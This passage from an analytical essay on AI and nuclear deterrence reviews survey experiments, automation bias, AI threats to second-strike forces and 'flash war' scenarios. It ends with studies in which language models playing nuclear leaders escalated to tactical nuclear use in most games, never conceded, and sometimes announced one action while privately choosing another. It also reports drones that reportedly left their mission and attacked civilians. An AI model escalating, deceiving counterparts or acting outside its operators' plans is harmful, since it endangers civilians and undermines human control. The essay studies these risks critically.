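| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated compared with human-controlled | Willingness to cross the red line, automated compared with human-controlled |
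|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | Support about 9 percentage points lower |

Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to fight, even though they thought Russia was about equally likely to launch with or without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from a machine.

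Automation mattered less to the MPs than whether Putin mentioned nuclear weapons. Compared with the vague warning, the explicit threat under Putin's control raised their opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat added another 0.18. Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automated threats were "more credible". This is true of both public samples, but the MPs found automated threats more credible only in comparison with the vague warning.

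Such threats could also harm the state that makes them. In the first public sample, both kinds of explicit nuclear threat increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation raised respondents' fear of an accidental launch by over 13 percentage points, but had no significant effect on the MPs' fear.

The results give Wilner and Babb's idea of moral asymmetry some support, at least for nuclear weapons. They don't show whether a threat to let drones choose their own targets would work the same way. The sample of MPs was small, and people's survey answers about one imaginary crisis may not match how they would behave in a real one. The nuclear powers also don't divide quite as Wilner and Babb expected. Schwartz and Horowitz note that China, like the United States, Britain and France, has committed to limiting automation in nuclear command.

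The experiment also leaves out the signalling problem. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Russia's automated system was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that the system was on and that Putin had no secret way to switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty about whether the system was on could make the threat less effective.

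## Machine speed, human judgement and the risk of escalation

### Reading an adversary's motives

The computer in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment follows a fixed order to launch. Wilner and Babb are also concerned with a less drastic use of AI, in which software advises leaders who don't understand how it reached its conclusions.

Deterrence depends on how an adversary thinks, so the defender has to judge what the adversary wants and fears. Suppose a neighbouring government moves troops to the border a month before an election. It may be planning an invasion, or it may only want to look tough to voters. A threat might stop an invasion, but it might also push a government that was only posturing to go further, because withdrawing would now look weak. The number of troops doesn't show which is true, but a diplomat who has known the president for years might be able to tell.

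Wilner and Babb think AI could damage this kind of judgement by "superficially imposing rationality on political decisions". A program might report a 70 per cent chance that the neighbour will back down if threatened. The figure looks carefully reasoned, but the program may have based it on past crises that had little in common with this one, and the leader can't check. The leader would then be relying on the calculation instead of trying to understand the adversary.

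They also suggest that AI might remove emotion from coercion altogether. This might make some crises less dangerous, since anger and wounded pride have helped start wars, but it might also remove the fear that can hold leaders back. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) writes that intense fear underpinned Kennedy's and Khrushchev's responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Leaders who get unemotional advice from AI would still have emotions, however, so AI would remove emotion completely only if it made the decisions itself.

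Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay are more optimistic about the place of human judgement. In a 2020 essay for Brookings, they argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and judgement more valuable, because somebody still has to decide what the predictions are for. On this view, a government that let software replace its experts on the neighbour would be using the software badly. Wilner and Babb worry that leaders may do this anyway when short of time.

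### Why leaders may defer to software

Wilner and Babb take this point from *The Machine Beneath* (2018), in which three American military officers, Price, Walker and Wiley, call people "poor judges of risk under complexity". A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported missile launch can't read the intelligence or question the analysts. A program that has already compared thousands of reports can offer an answer at once. If the president ignores that answer and it turns out to be right, the decision will be very hard to defend.

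In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking to explain the effect of time pressure. People in a hurry rely more on fast thinking. Horowitz thinks AI adds the temptation to leave the judgement to an algorithm. Psychologists call excessive trust in machines automation bias.

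There is good evidence of automation bias. Horowitz describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. The people who had the aid did worse than those who didn't. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted a faulty identification system and fired on friendly aircraft.

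Human checks can also become very brief in war. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, cites an investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call into software that picked out people in Gaza as targets. Operators said they sometimes spent 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, and often checked only that the person was male. The case suggests that people can keep the formal power to overrule a machine but hardly use it, although approving a strike is a different task from judging whether a government will give in to a threat.

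In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, distrusted the report and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, which it had. Horowitz fears that a future officer might believe a false alarm from a more impressive system. Engineers would have to train that system on simulated attacks, because they have no large set of real ones.

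Better software could help too. If it confirmed or ruled out a launch in one minute instead of five, the president would have four more minutes to think. Horowitz considers this a possible benefit, provided the software works and governments use the extra time to deliberate.

### Fear of losing nuclear launchers

Lohn and Geist (2018) point out in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling any nuclear weapons. A country that keeps its missiles on trucks relies on hiding them for its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If it believes a rival's AI can find all the trucks, it may fire its missiles in a crisis rather than risk losing them.

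This example uses invented numbers. A country has 50 launchers, and its rival can find and destroy 80 per cent of them, so the country expects 10 to survive. If AI raises the rival's success rate to 98 per cent, the country expects only one to survive. It would need 500 launchers to get back to 10 survivors. It might therefore start an arms race, or plan to launch at the first sign of an attack, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

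The idea comes from workshops that the RAND Corporation held in May and June 2017. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that the workshops brought together people from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry. Geist and Lohn wrote up the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), where they warn that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles could have a large effect. Defense One also describes a danger that doesn't depend on finding launchers, which is that commanders could order a strike because someone has fed their AI assistant false information.

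Wilner and Babb use the workshops to argue that AI could lead both to the early use of nuclear weapons and to their spread. These outcomes partly offset each other, because a country that builds more launchers worsens the arms race but has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Geist and Lohn also allow for a calmer future, in which AI systems are stabilising because they make fewer errors than people.

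The workshops collected expert opinion about the future. No country is known to have fired or prepared to fire a nuclear weapon because of a rival's AI. Horowitz doubts that AI will make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to track every launcher in a large country at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. At sea, drones searching for submarines would have little power and poor communications, and keeping watch would take a huge number of sensors.

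These obstacles make it less likely that AI can find all of a country's launchers, but a mistaken belief that it can might be enough to cause a panic. That is why it matters that states can't easily judge each other's AI. A frightened country can instead use AI to hide its launchers better, an option Geist develops in his later book.

### A war between machines

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within the hour, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to each other. Wilner and Babb fear that military systems could start a "flash war" in the same way.

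Suppose a faulty sensor leads country A's software to report that country B is preparing to fire missiles. The software puts A's air defences on alert. B's software detects the alert, classifies it as preparation for an attack and sends B's bombers to other airfields. A's software then treats this movement as proof that its original report was correct. If the systems can also launch cyberattacks or fire weapons without human approval, the two countries may be fighting before their leaders discover the faulty sensor.

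Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, defines inadvertent escalation as one side crossing a line that it considers unimportant but the other considers significant. For example, one side might regard its own alert as defensive while the other regards it as a threat. People make this mistake without computers, but they usually have time to call each other. Johnson expects AI to leave less time for this.

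Price and colleagues tell a fictional story about such a war. On the morning of 17 May 2024, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. AI triggers the war, which lasts about two hours. Neither country had intended a nuclear exchange, and they could have avoided it. Price and colleagues use the story to explore how leaders under time pressure might come to depend on AI advice.

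Human leaders approve the nuclear exchange in this story, so a rule that only people may authorise nuclear weapons wouldn't have prevented it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of that commitment. But the story can't show how probable such a war is, because its writers chose the ending.

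Parts of the flash war idea have precedents. Early-warning systems have given false alarms, and trading programs have triggered each other. Vision of Humanity describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven Russian V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission, formed a holding pattern and coordinated attacks on vehicles and civilians. If the report is accurate, military machines have already acted together in a way their operators didn't plan. But the drones were all on the same side in a war that had been going on for years. Nobody has documented a war that started because two countries' systems reacted to each other.

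The comparison with the stock market is also imperfect, because an exchange can stop trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike. This makes a flash war more dangerous than a flash crash, but it also gives armed forces a stronger reason to prevent a flash war. Horowitz argues that militaries test their systems carefully and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Ships and aircraft also take time to move, so people would have more opportunity to intervene in a conflict fought with them than in a cyber conflict. Goldfarb and Lindsay even expect AI to make wars longer and less decisive.

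### Advantages that expire

Wilner and Babb point out that AI predictions may go out of date quickly. This matters most in a crisis, where it could press a government to decide urgently whether to attack. A program might predict that the enemy's air defences will have a gap for the next six hours. If the general waits for diplomats to finish talking, the enemy will probably use its own software to find the gap and close it. The enemy's generals may have similar predictions about gaps in their opponent's defences, so each government also has to worry that the other will attack first.

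This argument is mostly deduction. Trading firms and hackers do exploit short-lived opportunities, but they lose far less from a mistake than a country that starts a war. Wilner and Babb give no case in which a government attacked because an AI prediction was about to expire.

A short-lived prediction also gives a leader a reason to hesitate, because it may already be wrong if the enemy's software changes its plans every few hours. Striking first is tempting mainly when it would prevent serious retaliation. A gap in air defences might therefore encourage a border raid, but it wouldn't make a nuclear attack sensible against a country that could retaliate from submarines.

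### How much depends on AI itself

James Johnson is the most pessimistic of the scholars considered here. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), he argues that existing theories of deterrence "are not applicable" once intelligent machines enter nuclear decisions, and that the results will be destabilising. Wilner thinks scholars can adapt the theory, as he has already done for terrorism. He and Babb present their work on AI as a continuation of that project.

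Johnson and Wilner disagree less than it seems, since Johnson's list of what deterrence requires is close to Wilner's. Johnson's 2021 article also uses Barry Posen's older account of inadvertent escalation to analyse AI, which suggests that the existing theory is still useful. Johnson concedes that the debate is largely speculative because nobody has yet seen how AI affects a real nuclear crisis, so his firm prediction of instability goes further than his evidence.

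Horowitz thinks the danger depends mainly on how confident nuclear states are in their second-strike forces. A country that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to hand important nuclear tasks to unreliable software, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack might accept the risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States. He gives a similar explanation for Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, a torpedo that could supposedly wait near an enemy's coast for years.

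Wilner and Babb worry that a vulnerable country will fire its missiles early or build more of them. In Horowitz's account, it may also automate its warning or launch systems, which would make a war between machines more likely. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Scholars disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

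Horowitz also expects the risk to change over time. Armed forces may trust AI too much when it is new, then too little after accidents, and only later learn what it can do. Overconfidence is the greatest danger, but too little trust could also be harmful if officers ignore a system that has correctly identified a false alarm. He says there is still too little evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

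Wilner and Babb cite Caitlin Talmadge, an American scholar of nuclear escalation, among those who hold that new technology doesn't necessarily cause escalation. This is an important objection, though they mention it only in a footnote. If Britain developed AI that could track French submarines, France would probably be annoyed but wouldn't prepare for nuclear war. The same technology could be very dangerous between India and Pakistan. The three paths to escalation described above all begin with governments that already fear each other, so AI may worsen a conflict without being its main cause.

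Lonergan makes a related objection to treating military AI as one thing. Software that schedules fuel deliveries has different effects from software that recommends targets, and threats to deny an attack have different effects from threats to punish it. She therefore doesn't expect AI to affect deterrence uniformly. If the software is reliable, better information about an adversary's intentions could prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding. But decisions that a government has delegated to AI and can't easily reverse would weaken reassurance, as would very fast punishment. Wilner and Babb also describe benefits and dangers, but more often discuss AI as a single force that changes deterrence as a whole.

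### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Wilner and Babb cite Kenneth Payne's view that AI favours offence. Payne has since tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

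On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its rival would do. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both models chose at the same time, from options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model knew this was a mistake. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

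| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 25% | 38% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender. After nuclear threats or attacks, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents made its already extreme choices worse.

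GPT-5.2 changed the most when there was a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without one and in all of its games with one. The deadline meant that the game would end on a certain turn, so a losing model had one last chance to win. It didn't give the model less time to think, so the result doesn't show that time pressure damages judgement. The result is closer to Wilner and Babb's argument about expiring advantages, but it is weak evidence for that too, because in some scenarios the models were told outright that the opportunity might not come again. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios.

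The game's rules may explain much of the aggression. The side that acted more forcefully on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. The models had the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalation gained territory. A real leader would also have to consider the destruction of their own cities, and would probably be frightened. Payne used no human players for comparison, and he notes that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence.

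Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varied the country and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version of the model that used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, never chose to use them.

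Part of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. Payne found twice that share, so the rules, the scenarios and the models' reactions to each other probably account for much of the rest.

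Payne ran all his games in English, but Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of these questions, they sometimes chose a nuclear threat or attack and sometimes a non-nuclear option. A leader who asked such a model once, in a hurry, wouldn't know that asking again might produce very different advice.
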